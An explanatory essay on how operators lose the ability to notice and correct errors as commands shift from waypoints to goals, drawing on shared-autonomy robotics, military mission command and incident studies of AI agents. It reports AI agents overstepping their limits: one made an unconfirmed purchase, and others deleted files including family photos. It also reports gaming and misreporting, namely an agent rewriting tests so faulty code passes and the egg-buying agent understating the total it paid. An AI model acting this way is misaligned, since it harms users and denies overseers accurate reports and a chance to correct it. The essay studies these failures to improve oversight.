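# What operators lose in correction ability as commands shift from waypoints to goals

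## What changes when an operator gives a goal instead of waypoints

An operator gives a command and is responsible for correcting what follows. The operator might be the user of a robot arm, an army commander, or an office worker who has set a software agent to tidy a folder of files. A waypoint command specifies the intermediate positions or actions, so anyone can compare the execution with them. A goal command specifies only the end state and leaves the steps to the robot, military unit or software that carries it out.

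Operators in robotics, armies and, more recently, software have shifted much of their work from waypoint to goal commands, mostly for good reasons. The shift also changes what they can do when something goes wrong.

### One delivery, three commands

Suppose a nurse is using a small courier robot to send a box of blood samples from a clinic at one end of a hospital site to the laboratory half a kilometre away.

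The operator could send the robot a list of waypoints: leave by the north door, follow the covered walkway to the pharmacy, cross the service road at the marked crossing, enter the laboratory by its east door, and stop at the counter. The robot would then make only small decisions, such as how to get round a parked trolley. Baker, Bridgwater and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an immersive user interface for waypoint navigation of mobile robots*, class this as a fairly low level of autonomy because the operator still does all the mission and task planning.

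The operator could instead name a destination, as in "take this to the laboratory." The robot would then choose the doors and turns, and decide whether to wait for a lift or go round.

The nurse could instead state the purpose, such as "get the samples to the lab before they spoil." This adds a condition about time and temperature, but it also makes the destination less fixed, because going there is now a means to an end. If the main laboratory has lost power, a capable enough robot might take the box to a different one, leave it in a fridge on the way, or hand it to a van driver. The order doesn't specify whether the nurse would want any of these.

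| Command | What it fixes | What it leaves open | What the operator can check on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | Positions and their order | Steering between them | Distance from the line, at any moment |
| Destination | Where the box ends up | The whole route | Time and distance remaining |
| Purpose | The condition the samples must arrive in | Route, carrier, perhaps the destination | Age and temperature of the samples |

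*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) divides tasks in general into roughly the same layers: an operational level of immediate actions, a tactical level of short-term sequencing, and a strategic level of broader goals.

The last column matters most for correction. A waypoint list doubles as a yardstick. Join the waypoints into a line *L*, write *x(t)* for the robot's position at time *t*, and the deviation is the distance to the nearest point on the line:

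$$e(t) = \min_{p \in L} \lVert x(t) - p \rVert$$

The nurse can set an alarm to sound whenever *e(t)* exceeds three metres, without knowing why the robot left the line. Suppose that four minutes into the trip the robot is 60 metres off that line and moving away from the laboratory. Under the waypoint command this is a 60-metre error, but under the destination command she can't tell from the deviation alone whether anything is wrong. The robot may be taking a good route around a delivery van that has blocked the walkway, or it may be lost or heading to another laboratory. She can still watch the distance remaining, but it can rise during a sensible detour and fall quickly during a reckless short cut.

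Deviation from the waypoint list measures only how closely the robot follows the list. If the walkway has flooded, a robot with zero deviation drives into the water. Operators can also measure deviation under a goal command if the robot declares a plan. In the interface that Baker and colleagues built, the robot computes a path to the chosen target, the display lays that path over the operator's view, and a button on the controller stops the robot. *Hector UI* (2025), an interface for rescue robots, likewise shows a supervisor the planned path and the task list. But because the robot plans the path itself, a robot that has picked the wrong laboratory will show no deviation as it follows its path there.

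*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) offers a cruder substitute in a fictional story about an uncrewed ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to surgery. The commander picks one of three routes the vehicle proposes and orders it to report back if any departure from that route adds more than 5% to the expected travel time. Because the threshold is based on delay rather than position, the vehicle has some freedom to change its route while the commander can still monitor its progress against a number.

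### Where operators give goals

An early scale of command appears in Crandall and Goodrich's *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, which describes a system meant to let a person switch a remote robot between five levels: dormant, teleoperation (driving by joystick), waypoints, goal-biased autonomy and full autonomy. They implemented teleoperation, waypoints and a simple form of autonomy, all using the same steering routine. It combined a suggested direction with "votes" from seven of the robot's sonar sensors for open space or against obstacles, then drove the robot in the resulting direction. The suggestion came from the joystick in teleoperation, from icons the operator dropped on a map in waypoint mode, and from a constant "straight ahead" in the autonomous mode, which made the robot wander. They left using a goal to steer the wandering robot for later. *MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and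 colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter scale for teams of exploration robots. A person drives at driver level and specifies tasks at task level, while at mission level the robots generate the tasks and divide them among themselves.

In shared autonomy, a robot infers the user's goal from partial input and combines its own motion with the user's. The typical user has a motor impairment and moves a robot arm with a joystick. Asking for the goal outright often fails, as Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, point out, because goals can form a continuum: where exactly to put an object down, how large a bite of food to cut. So the robot guesses. In the system of Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, it keeps a probability *b(θ)* for each candidate goal *θ* and updates it with every movement of the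 stick:

$$b^{t+1}(\theta) \propto \pi_H(a_H^t \mid s^t, \theta)\, b^t(\theta)$$

Here *π_H* is the probability that a person who wanted *θ* would make the movement *a_H* in situation *s*. The arm then moves along a weighted average of the user's motion and the robot's, and if the user lets go of the stick, the robot takes over completely. The user never states the goal and can't see *b*. The robot can also take a long time to become confident in its guess. In a feeding experiment by Javdani and colleagues, a method that waited for confidence in a single goal first reached its threshold after 29.4 seconds on average, and assisted for only 31% of the time. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes a trade-off for designers, in which too little autonomy burdens the user and too much erodes the sense of control.

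Mission command is the military practice of ordering results and purpose while subordinates choose the method. It originated in the Prussian army under Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff from 1857, who wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders and leave tactical detail to the people on the spot. Under the U.S. Army's manual on command and control, *ADP 6-0* (2019), each order includes a commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state, meant to guide subordinates when the plan fails. The manual reprints an example from 1864, in which Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up the opposing army and get as far as he could into the enemy's interior, and promised to "leave you free to execute it in your own way". Grant also asked for Sherman's plan as early as possible, and Sherman sent it within the week. Soldiers now call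 the spoken version of this a backbrief, in which the subordinate tells the commander how he or she means to carry out the order. Armies still give detailed orders for operations that need precise synchronization, such as the landing phase of an air assault, but give fewer for the ground manoeuvre that follows.

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task given in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A classifier sorted the decisions in each session into planning (what to do, which approach, what counts as done) and execution (which files to change, which commands to run). People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. One prompt set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more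 than a hundred. These operators mostly give goals, with some waypoints mixed in. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, so how far operators move from waypoints to goals is partly a design choice.

### Why operators delegate by goal

The plainest reason to give a robot a goal is to save the operator's attention. Crandall and Goodrich plot a robot's effectiveness against the time since the operator last attended to it, and call the result a "neglect curve". A teleoperated robot is highly effective at first, but its effectiveness drops sharply almost at once. A fully autonomous robot holds steady at a lower level. A robot with waypoints falls between the two and becomes less effective as its list runs out. Anyone with several robots therefore needs commands that keep each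 one working while the operator attends to the others. Oberacker and colleagues tested this outdoors, with one operator and five robots on a mock lunar survey. One robot failed completely, and the team still finished 82.3% of its tasks. The operator's workload still came to 78.2%, even though the robots ran autonomously for most of the mission.

Slow links have the same effect as neglect. Crandall and Goodrich put the round-trip delay at about half a second between their laptop and their robot, 5 seconds to the Moon and 45 minutes to Mars, and they treat an operator who looks away as someone who has voluntarily added a delay. When Baker and colleagues had 37 people drive a simulated robot with and without a delay, the delay hurt direct control but had no significant effect on waypoint control. This result supports only the move from direct control to waypoints. Delay becomes a reason to use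 goals only when it lasts longer than a list of waypoints stays usable.

The U.S. Army's argument for mission command starts from the premise that no plan can cover every possibility. The enemy may do something unexpected, a route may become impassable, or units may use supplies at a different rate than planned. A list of steps is only as good as the forecast behind it, and in a fast-changing situation that forecast may soon be wrong, while the goal can still apply.

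The subordinate may also know more than the person giving the order. The platoon leader can see a bridge that the general can't, and the agent has just read code that its user hasn't looked at for a year. However, in Anthropic's figures, prompts from people whom the classifier rated as experts in the task set off about 12 actions each, compared with five for novices, so the operators who delegate most per instruction are those who know the subject best. They may not know the details but still be well placed to say what they want.

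Senft, Hagenow and colleagues (2021) state in *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation* that commands with a longer horizon tolerate bad connections and free the operator for other things, but leave fewer opportunities to react when something unexpected happens.

### The stages of a correction

A correction consists of noticing a deviation, deciding what to change, and getting the change to take effect. It helps to divide these steps further, because goal commands interfere with some parts more than others.

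Suppose the robot is carrying the samples toward the wrong building. The nurse has to notice that something is wrong and work out the cause. A blocked path, a navigation fault and a misread destination can all look the same on her map but need different remedies. She then has to choose a remedy and send a new command, which may take a moment to take effect if the robot is halfway across a road. Finally, someone may have to draw blood again because the samples have spent an extra twenty minutes out of the fridge. Every step before this repair has to happen within the correction window, which runs from when someone could first notice the error until nobody can prevent or undo its effect.

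When an operator gives waypoints, an error is easy to notice, and seeing where and how far the system deviated explains much of what went wrong. Often the operator can correct it with another waypoint. Under a goal command, understanding the error becomes the hard part, and an operator who skips it may reword the same order and have it misread the same way.

The later stages can fail under either kind of command. In the story by Hepworth and colleagues, a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7% to the trip, which exceeds the commander's limit. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. It is already partway along the detour when the commander approves. With *Hector UI*, a supervisor can pause the robot at any time, but to change the mission itself, the supervisor has to halt it first.

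Noticing an error quickly doesn't guarantee that an operator can correct it. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that showed when they became aware of it. Among the reports that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% of cases were wholly or partly unrecoverable, and another 29% took substantial effort to recover. The 83% is probably too high, since people don't report damage they haven't found, but many of these users still noticed the problem immediately and couldn't fully undo it.

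The six stages make up one turn of a control loop, and a working loop is only part of being in control. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), being in control also includes the ability to set and reset goals, a wide enough range of responses for the situation, and subsystems whose goals fit the overall one.

### Four kinds of error

What the operator has to understand, in the second of those stages, is usually which of four things has happened.

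An execution error occurs when the subordinate attempts a step but fails at it, as when the robot aims for the laboratory door, clips the frame and drops the box.

In a route error, the subordinate pursues the right goal by means the operator would have refused. For example, a robot might reach the laboratory on time but go through an isolation ward.

In an interpretation error, the subordinate pursues a different goal from the one the operator meant. For example, a robot might deliver samples promptly and undamaged, but to a teaching laboratory across the site instead of the intended one.

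An operator makes a specification error by stating a goal that doesn't serve his or her purpose. The nurse asked for the samples to arrive before they spoiled, and they did, at ten past six. But the analysts had already gone home at six, and the surgeon needed the results that evening.

Studies of agents have independently found most of these errors. Zhong and colleagues count 27 reports of incorrect tool use, which are execution errors. In one, an attempt to delete a file named "~" erased the user's home directory, because the shell treats that character as shorthand for the directory. They also count 50 cases of wrong scope, mostly route errors, such as searching the entire home directory for a file in one project, and 76 cases of wrong goal, such as deleting files that the user had asked to archive. The counts can overlap. *GIST-CMTF* (2026) calls the purest form of interpretation error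 "wrong-goal execution", where every tool call is valid but the whole sequence produces a result the user didn't intend.

The categories are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. Zhong and colleagues classify agents that rewrote a test so that faulty code would pass it as having the wrong goal. That is right if the user asked for working code, but if the user typed "make the tests pass", the agent did as it was told, and the fault lies at least partly in the specification. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), which sorts agent failures by cause, puts a misunderstood objective and a misunderstood constraint in the same class, although an operator would correct them differently. It also has a class for underspecified intent, meaning that the agent lacked information it needed. This differs from a specification error, where the instruction may be complete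 and clear but still describe the wrong result. An analyst who has only the transcript will struggle to find such an error, because what the operator wanted may not appear in it.

The kind of error also depends on the level of the command. If the nurse gave waypoints and the box of samples ended up in the teaching laboratory, the robot missed a turn, an execution error that would have shown up against the yardstick within metres. If she said "the laboratory", it is an interpretation error, and the robot's driving looked competent the whole way. If she gave only the purpose, it may not be an error, provided the teaching laboratory has a working analyser and someone to run it.

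## Which errors a goal command hides

When a nurse tells a courier robot to take samples to the laboratory instead of listing waypoints, she has fewer small failures to deal with but also less to check the robot against. Goal commands seem to make execution errors less of a burden and route and interpretation errors harder to see. This holds fairly well for robots and less well for software. Specification errors stay hidden under either kind of command.

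### The four errors under each kind of command

Under a waypoint command, an execution error appears as a deviation from the planned path, and the operator usually has to fix it. If the robot clips a door frame and stops, it stays there until the nurse operating it sends it somewhere else. If she gives it a destination instead, the robot can back up and try again or use another door, and she may notice only that it arrived two minutes late. She sees less of the error but also has less need to, because it is clear whether the robot got through the door.

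This works only if the robot can detect that it missed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 publicly reported incidents by how the interaction between a person and an AI system broke down. One involved the coding agent of Lovable, whose product builds web applications from a description. The agent inverted the logic of a login check, so the check let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. This was an execution error, because the agent attempted the right step but got it wrong, and nothing in the building or publishing process caught it. Someone will find a dropped box lying on the floor, but finding an inverted login check requires reading the code or testing it.

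With waypoints, the operator picks the route, so a route she would refuse can occur only between two waypoints or through her own mistake. With a destination, she gets no warning of a short cut through the isolation ward, and the result doesn't reveal it because the samples still arrive cold and on time. Similarly, removing the wrong files from a desktop looks much like tidying it while it is happening. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asked Claude Cowork, an agent from Anthropic, to clean up a desktop and couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.

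Interpretation errors rarely arise with waypoints, because coordinates leave little to interpret. If the nurse gives a destination instead and the robot heads for the teaching laboratory by mistake, the nurse can't tell from its movements until its route diverges from the route to the right laboratory. If the two routes share a corridor for the first 300 metres, the robot moves over that distance exactly as it would with the right goal.

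Neither waypoint commands nor goal commands expose a specification error. If the analysts go home at six and the robot arrives at ten past, it is too late, even though it has correctly followed its waypoints or reached its goal. Stating the purpose might help slightly, because a subordinate that knows the purpose can sometimes point out that the stated goal won't serve it, whereas a list of coordinates gives it no basis for objecting.

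Incident counts don't show how large these differences are. In 152 of the incidents that Wang and colleagues analysed, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. Of those, 114 came from systems with low autonomy, where a person took part in every step. These cases seem to count against the guess, but in most of them the error was in a finished output that looked right, such as a consultancy report with invented references, and nobody was giving waypoints in any useful sense. Wang and colleagues also warn that publicly reported incidents can't show how common a failure is. An experiment that gives people the same task under different commands is better evidence.

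### What operators gain by giving goals

Leeper, Hsiao and colleagues (2012), in *Strategies for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Grasping*, ran such an experiment with 48 adults, most of whom knew little about robots. Each person used a mouse and a screen to make a remote robot pick up household objects. There were three scenes: a cluttered table, the same table with six fragile-looking vases added, and a small shelf. People had ten minutes for each scene. The researchers gave each person one of four methods:

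| Method | What the person specified | What the robot did | Objects grasped in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | The gripper's movement, in real time | Followed the mouse | 3.7 |
| Waypoints | A series of gripper positions | Moved straight to each one | 3.1 |
| Grasp execution | The final grasp | Planned the arm's path around obstacles | 6.2 |
| Grasp planning | The area to grasp in, then a choice of grasp | Suggested grasps and planned the path | 6.1 |

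The big gain comes between waypoints and grasp execution, when the robot takes over the path from the person. People who left the path to the robot also caused fewer major collisions than people with direct control, even though the robot's motion planner caused seven of its own. This supports the guess about execution errors, since the planner prevented more mistakes than it made. Adding grasp suggestions brought no further gain, and on the cramped shelf people did better without them. People who gave goals got more done but did not report a lower mental load.

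The experiment also suggests which errors the operators missed. The interface coloured a grasp green once the robot had checked that the arm could reach it without a collision. The robot did not check whether the object would be stable in the gripper or whether the gripper would hit anything. The planner allowed the gripper to push neighbouring objects aside on its final approach so that it could reach things in clutter. An operator might well reject that approach next to a vase, but the grasp would still be green. Leeper and colleagues noticed that able operators often relied on these checked grasps instead of doing their own analysis. One operator reported that they "executed without fully verifying and the grasp failed". The researchers did not count how many bad grasps operators accepted this way.

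A newer comparison suggests that shared autonomy can save time without bringing the robot's commands closer to the user's. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 12 people steer a robot arm to pick up one of three pieces of stationery, using either plain remote control or standard shared autonomy. In some tasks the user kept one goal throughout, and in others a sound signaled the user to switch to a different item, or to switch and then switch back. The researchers measured disagreement as one minus the average cosine of the angle between the user's command and the robot's, so two commands in the same direction score zero. Shared autonomy shortened the tasks but did not noticeably reduce disagreement. When users switched goals and then switched back, disagreement was higher than under plain remote control.

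### How a robot's guess gains authority

The way shared autonomy combines the two commands explains why a user can be slow to notice that the robot has the wrong goal.

Suppose a person is steering a robot arm toward a table where a glass and a mug stand close together. Before the first movement of the joystick, the robot assigns each a probability of 0.5. Each input is slightly more likely to come from a person who wants one object than from a person who wants the other, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that ratio. If every input favours the glass by 0.55 to 0.45, then after *n* inputs the odds are

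$$\frac{b(\text{glass})}{b(\text{mug})} = \left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{n}$$

The belief in the glass is 0.55 after one input, just under 0.60 after two, and 0.65 after three.

Liu and colleagues model the user as more likely to push the stick in a given direction the closer it brings the arm to the goal and the less effort it takes. When two objects lie in almost the same direction, a push toward one also brings the arm closer to the other, so each input carries little information. But the updating rule treats the inputs as independent evidence, so many weak inputs add up to high confidence. This is fine if the errors in the inputs are random. But if the user wants a mug and their hand drifts slightly left, toward a glass, every input has the same bias, and the estimated probability that they want the glass keeps rising.

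In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) describe another way a robot can become confident without good reason. Many methods simplify inference of the user's goal by using only the arm's starting and current positions. Once the robot is helping, it partly determines the current position, so its own motion would count as evidence for the goal it already favoured. Javdani et al. avoid this feedback by updating the robot's belief about the goal from the user's inputs alone.

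The robot then blends its own command *a_R* with the user's command *a_H*:

$$a = \beta\, a_H + (1-\beta)\, a_R$$

Here *β* is the user's share. The system of Liu and colleagues reduces it as the belief *b* in the leading goal rises and the distance *d* to that goal falls. With the settings of their computer simulation, where distances are in pixels, the rule is

$$\beta = 0.6 - 0.4\,\alpha\,\gamma, \qquad \alpha = \frac{b-0.6}{0.4}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{800-d}{700}$$

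where *α* and *γ* can't go below 0 or above 1. The user therefore supplies at most 60% of the command and, as long as the stick is in use, at least 20%. The robot's share starts to grow when its belief passes 0.6.

The table below is an illustration that uses those settings and the simulation's layout, with two targets 30 pixels apart horizontally and 20 vertically. The strength of the evidence and the rate of one input every half second are invented. The arm moves along a line between the two targets at its full speed of 50 pixels a second.

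| Inputs so far | Belief in the glass | Pixels left to the glass | Angle between glass and mug, seen from the arm | Robot's share of the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 550 | 2° | 40% |
| 3 | 0.65 | 475 | 2° | 42% |
| 10 | 0.88 | 300 | 4° | 60% |
| 18 | 0.97 | 100 | 10° | 77% |

After three inputs the robot is gaining authority, while the two objects are still about two degrees apart and the motion suits either of them. By the time they are ten degrees apart, the arm is two seconds from the glass and the robot supplies more than three quarters of the command. If the user notices the error now and pushes the stick straight back, the arm keeps moving forward at about 55% of full speed. At the start, the same push would have moved it backward. The push also counts as evidence about the goal, so the robot's share will fall, but only as its belief does. Letting go of the stick makes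 things worse, because the robot then takes over completely.

Different numbers would change the timing but not the pattern. Moving the arm closer to two objects makes them easier to tell apart but also gives the robot more authority. An interpretation error therefore tends to become visible just when the robot has most of the control.

This design makes sense when the robot has the right goal, because joystick users most need help in the last few centimetres. Many systems tie help to confidence in some form. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) notes that users often lose control authority when the robot predicts their intent with high confidence, and that these confidence estimates are noisy. How well the design works therefore depends heavily on how often the robot is wrong and how serious those errors are.

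*Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) measured what operators lose when a robot pursues the wrong goal. Eight students steered a robot by moving their own arms and were told to reach for the farther of two objects. In half of the tasks, the robot helped them toward it. In the other half, the robot headed for whichever object was closest, which at first was the wrong one. Its confidence depended only on how near it was to its own target. A timid version of the robot helped more as its confidence rose but never took over, while an aggressive version took control as soon as its confidence passed a threshold.

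The average task took about 28 seconds, and tasks took 30 seconds longer when the robot had the wrong goal than when it had the right one. Aggressive help toward the wrong goal was the most harmful, but on hard tasks with the right goal, every user was faster with the aggressive version. With only eight users, the exact figures don't mean much, and the users' comments are more informative. After seeing the robot go wrong, they said they no longer trusted the aggressive version and couldn't tell from its motion whether it was right.

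One response is for the robot to put off guessing. In the method of Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, the robot picks the motion that does best on average across all the goals it considers possible. If moving forward helps with both the glass and the mug, it moves forward before it has determined which one the user wants. An early wrong guess then does less harm, but the user can learn even less from the early motion. In their test, people finished sooner and with less input than under the usual method of predicting one goal and blending. Even so, they tended to prefer the usual method, citing a trade-off between speed and control. This surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had found that users mostly cared about speed.

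### Motion that reveals the guess

The problem in the table would be much smaller if the user could tell what the robot had inferred while the two objects were still two degrees apart. Liu and colleagues try to achieve this through the way the arm moves. They call a motion legible if it would be much more probable from someone who wanted the inferred goal *θ\** than from someone who wanted the most easily confused alternative:

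$$\mathcal{L}(a_R) = \log \pi_H(a_R \mid s, \theta^*) - \log \max_{\theta \neq \theta^*} \pi_H(a_R \mid s, \theta)$$

At each moment the robot chooses the action with the highest value of *λℒ + Q*, where *Q* is higher the closer the action brings it to the goal and *λ* sets how much legibility (*ℒ*) matters. The robot takes the shortest path when *λ* is zero. With a higher *λ*, it swings out to the glass's side early, which makes the path a little longer.

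Two studies tested this. In the simulation, 20 people used a game controller to steer a dot toward one of the two close targets. Each person did five trials with no legibility, five with medium (*λ* = 5) and five with high (*λ* = 10), in random order and without knowing which was which. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and asked the person whether the robot had understood their intention and which target it had inferred.

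| | Shortest path | Medium legibility | High legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Correctly named the target it had inferred | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Rating for how intuitive it was (out of 10) | 3.9 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| Rating for collaboration (out of 10) | 4.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The 54% figure matters most for correction. With only two targets, it means that people watching an ordinary shared-autonomy system did about as well as chance at the halfway point. Legible motion has a very large effect, and nearly all of it comes with the medium setting. Some people found the high setting too assertive.

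In the other study, 15 people steered a real robot arm to one of two small boxes 8 cm apart. Each person did ten trials, half with legible motion and half without. Legible motion cut people's effort on the stick by 27%, which suggests that they realised sooner that they could leave the rest to the robot. Intuitiveness ratings rose from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10, but trials took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). The researchers didn't interrupt these trials to ask people what the robot had inferred, because stopping the arm midway would have raised safety risks. The direct evidence that people can read the robot's guess therefore comes only from the simulation.

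Neither study tested what happens when the robot is confident and wrong, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In the worked example, legible motion could let the user discover the error near the second row of the table, when they still supply 58% of the command, instead of at the last row. But a robot that moves emphatically toward the wrong object might be harder to steer away from it, and people who have learned that clear motion means the robot has understood may let go of the stick too soon. There is no data on whether the benefit of earlier discovery outweighs these risks.

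Chen and colleagues tried to convey the robot's guess through touch. When the robot's confidence is low, its arm feels sluggish if the user pushes it away from the inferred goal. When confidence is high, the arm pulls toward that goal. This reduced disagreement between the user's commands and the robot's, especially when users changed their minds. Some of that agreement may have come from users following the robot, since they reported adjusting their movements to its cues. Following the robot helps only if it has inferred the right goal, and otherwise makes the error worse.

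### Goals that nobody put on the list

So far the robot has been choosing from a fixed list that includes the user's real goal. If the user instead wants a spoon and the list has only the glass and the mug, their two probabilities must still add up to one, so one of them is always at least 0.5. A steady push toward the spoon raises the probability of whichever listed object lies closer to that direction. Because the robot's model has no option for "neither", the robot can become very confident in the wrong goal.

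*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed list of goals with one that a language model keeps updating. The model receives a description of the scene and of what the user has done so far, and proposes likely goals such as "open the oven". The system samples proposals until it estimates that at least 95% of further ones would repeat a goal it already has, then drops goals that came up only once. It weighs the remaining goals by how well the user's movements match the motion each would require. If the user's movements point away from all of these motions, the robot hands back full control.

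The blending is also much more cautious. The robot doesn't help until its belief in one goal exceeds 0.8, and then it supplies only 10% of the command, so the user can always override it. With the weak evidence in the glass-and-mug example, help would start at the seventh input instead of the third, and a user who pulled the other way would easily override it.

Twelve people compared this system with plain remote control and two other recent assistants on a range of kitchen and tabletop tasks, and eleven preferred it. It was no faster than remote control and about as successful, but people spent less time steering. One of the other assistants, CASPER, takes over a whole skill once it has settled on a goal. It often inferred the wrong goal, and users had to keep overriding it until it found the right one. Users told the second assistant, SAPS, their goal aloud. Eight of the twelve still ranked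 it last, and users complained that it "often resisted their inputs". Telling a robot the goal removes one source of interpretation error, but the robot can still pursue that goal in a way the user doesn't want.

The handover to the user can also fail, because it happens only when the user's movement points more than 90 degrees away from the motion for every listed goal. If the user wants the unlisted spoon and it lies just behind the glass, their movements fit the glass quite well, and the robot will help with the glass. Unusual goals are most likely to drop off the list because the language model rarely proposes them. The 10% cap limits the damage in these cases, but it also limits how much the robot can help.

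### A request to find eggs

Software agents can go wrong in a similar way. In the Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), the journalist Geoffrey Fowler tries Operator, an early OpenAI agent that uses a web browser by itself. He asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and logged it in to his grocery delivery services. He didn't think at the time about the saved credit cards this gave it access to.

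On Mercato, the agent found eggs for $5.99, with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. It switched to Instacart instead, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. The agent had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and a tip, priority delivery and fees brought the bill to $31.43. It reported the purchase in its chat window afterwards, but gave the total as $19.68.

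Wang and colleagues class this as a boundary violation, meaning that the agent did more than the user understood he had delegated. It was the most common type of failure in their collection, with 261 of the 695 incidents. But we can't tell from that label what went wrong. If the agent treated the request as an order to buy, it made an interpretation error. If it went through the checkout to find the final price, it made a route error. Fowler could reconstruct some of the steps but not the reason for the purchase. The wrong total was a separate execution error, probably because the checkout page didn't show all the fees. There may even be a small specification error, since "cheapest" could refer to the eggs, which were $5.99, or to the whole bill, which was subject to a $20 minimum.

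To find out what a delivery of eggs will cost, you put them in the basket and go to the checkout, where the fees appear. Buying them takes one more click. The two goals require almost the same actions until the last step, as with the glass and the mug. Even if Fowler had been watching, he might have seen nothing wrong until the agent reached the order button. A list of steps (open each site, read the total, report back) would have excluded a purchase, and a simple program could have flagged one. OpenAI said that the agent was supposed to ask for confirmation before any purchase, and that it had made a mistake.

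Fowler did catch another of the agent's errors. He had asked it to find a less expensive plan from his internet provider, Comcast, and it reported one for $13 a month. He was paying $68, so this seemed too low. He checked the agent's browser window and saw "-$13", meaning $13 less than his current plan. When he asked for the full price, the agent got it right and added that it would rise by $16 after an introductory period. The plan was less expensive, as he had asked, but the increase made it a bad deal. He had his current bill to check the agent's answer against, and the agent hadn't signed him up for anything yet.

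## How stated intent is misread: the evidence from mission command

Armies have given goal commands for much longer than roboticists or software companies have, and to subordinates far better prepared to interpret them. A company commander in the U.S. Army has spent years learning the same vocabulary as the battalion commander who gives the orders, and can ask about anything unclear. If such officers still misread each other's goals, clearer wording is unlikely to be enough to prevent misreading by a courier robot or a shopping agent.

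### The rules of mission command

Mission command grew out of the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of the Prussian army at Jena. Moltke doubted that commanders gained much by correcting their subordinates during a campaign. He called the advantage of constant personal intervention "largely illusory" because it ruined the subordinates' effectiveness and left the commander with more tasks than anyone could finish. The German army wrote his ideas into its regulations in 1888. By 1905 the U.S. Army was instructing its officers to stress the object of an order and "leave open the means to be employed".

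The U.S. Army's 2019 manual, ADP 6-0, was still current in March 2026, according to the *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table* (2026), an unofficial draft list from the Army's headquarters for Europe and Africa (USAREUR-AF).

In the Army, a mission order is one that leaves the method to the subordinate. Its statement of intent may include a few key tasks for the force as a whole. A statement longer than a short paragraph is probably too long, because soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. Subordinates may use their initiative only within that intent.

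The Army calls this disciplined initiative. A subordinate follows the plan until it no longer fits the situation, and then has a duty to act on the intent instead. If there is time, the subordinate first tells the commander what has changed and recommends a response. If the commander is out of reach, or the opportunity will pass too soon, the subordinate must depart from the orders. A subordinate who isn't sure whether to call or to act should act, as long as the action fits the intent. The Army's 1941 field manual was blunter, warning that inaction would "warrant more severe censure than an error of judgment".

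Commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. Subordinates answer to the commander for how they use their authority, and the commander alone answers for the outcome. A commander is therefore responsible for a route error even when a subordinate chose the route.

The manual's example of initiative at its best is the landing in Sicily in July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Instead of spending hours regrouping, small parties cut communication lines, set up roadblocks and ambushed any enemy troops they found. The most exaggerated German reports put their number at ten times the real one. No commander could have corrected these men, but they needed little correction. Their goal was unusually hard to misread, because almost any damage they did behind the beaches helped the landing.

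### What the commander keeps for correction

Under mission command, commanders still have a duty to check on their subordinates. They keep several ways of finding and fixing errors, but each can fail.

| Measure | What the commander gets from it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Backbrief | The subordinate's plan, before it starts | Something happens that the plan doesn't cover |
| Phase lines and checkpoints | How far the unit has got | The unit is on schedule but doing the wrong thing |
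| Reports that the situation has changed | Warning that the plan may no longer fit | The subordinate hasn't noticed, or can't get through |
| Reporting an action, then proceeding unless denied | A chance to stop the next step | The commander doesn't read the message in time |
| Tighter control in some phases | A timetable to compare the units with | The timetable itself is wrong |

Phase lines are lines on the map, often along a road or river, that units report crossing. A military checkpoint is just a named place, and a unit doesn't have to stop there. The Army wants commanders to place both so that they restrict movement as little as possible but still give everyone common reference points when someone has to leave the plan. They offer some of the benefits of waypoints without requiring units to follow them. An officer who has abandoned the planned route can still report being two hours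 late at a particular river, and the commander can work out what this means for the other units.

Subordinates should, as far as possible, report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander forbids it. This is much quicker than waiting for permission, and the commander's veto can also serve as a checkpoint for an AI agent. But the commander's silence then counts as consent, even if the report never arrived. In the story by Hepworth and colleagues, the vehicle's request for guidance failed to get through and it took its detour, much as the Army would want a lieutenant to do.

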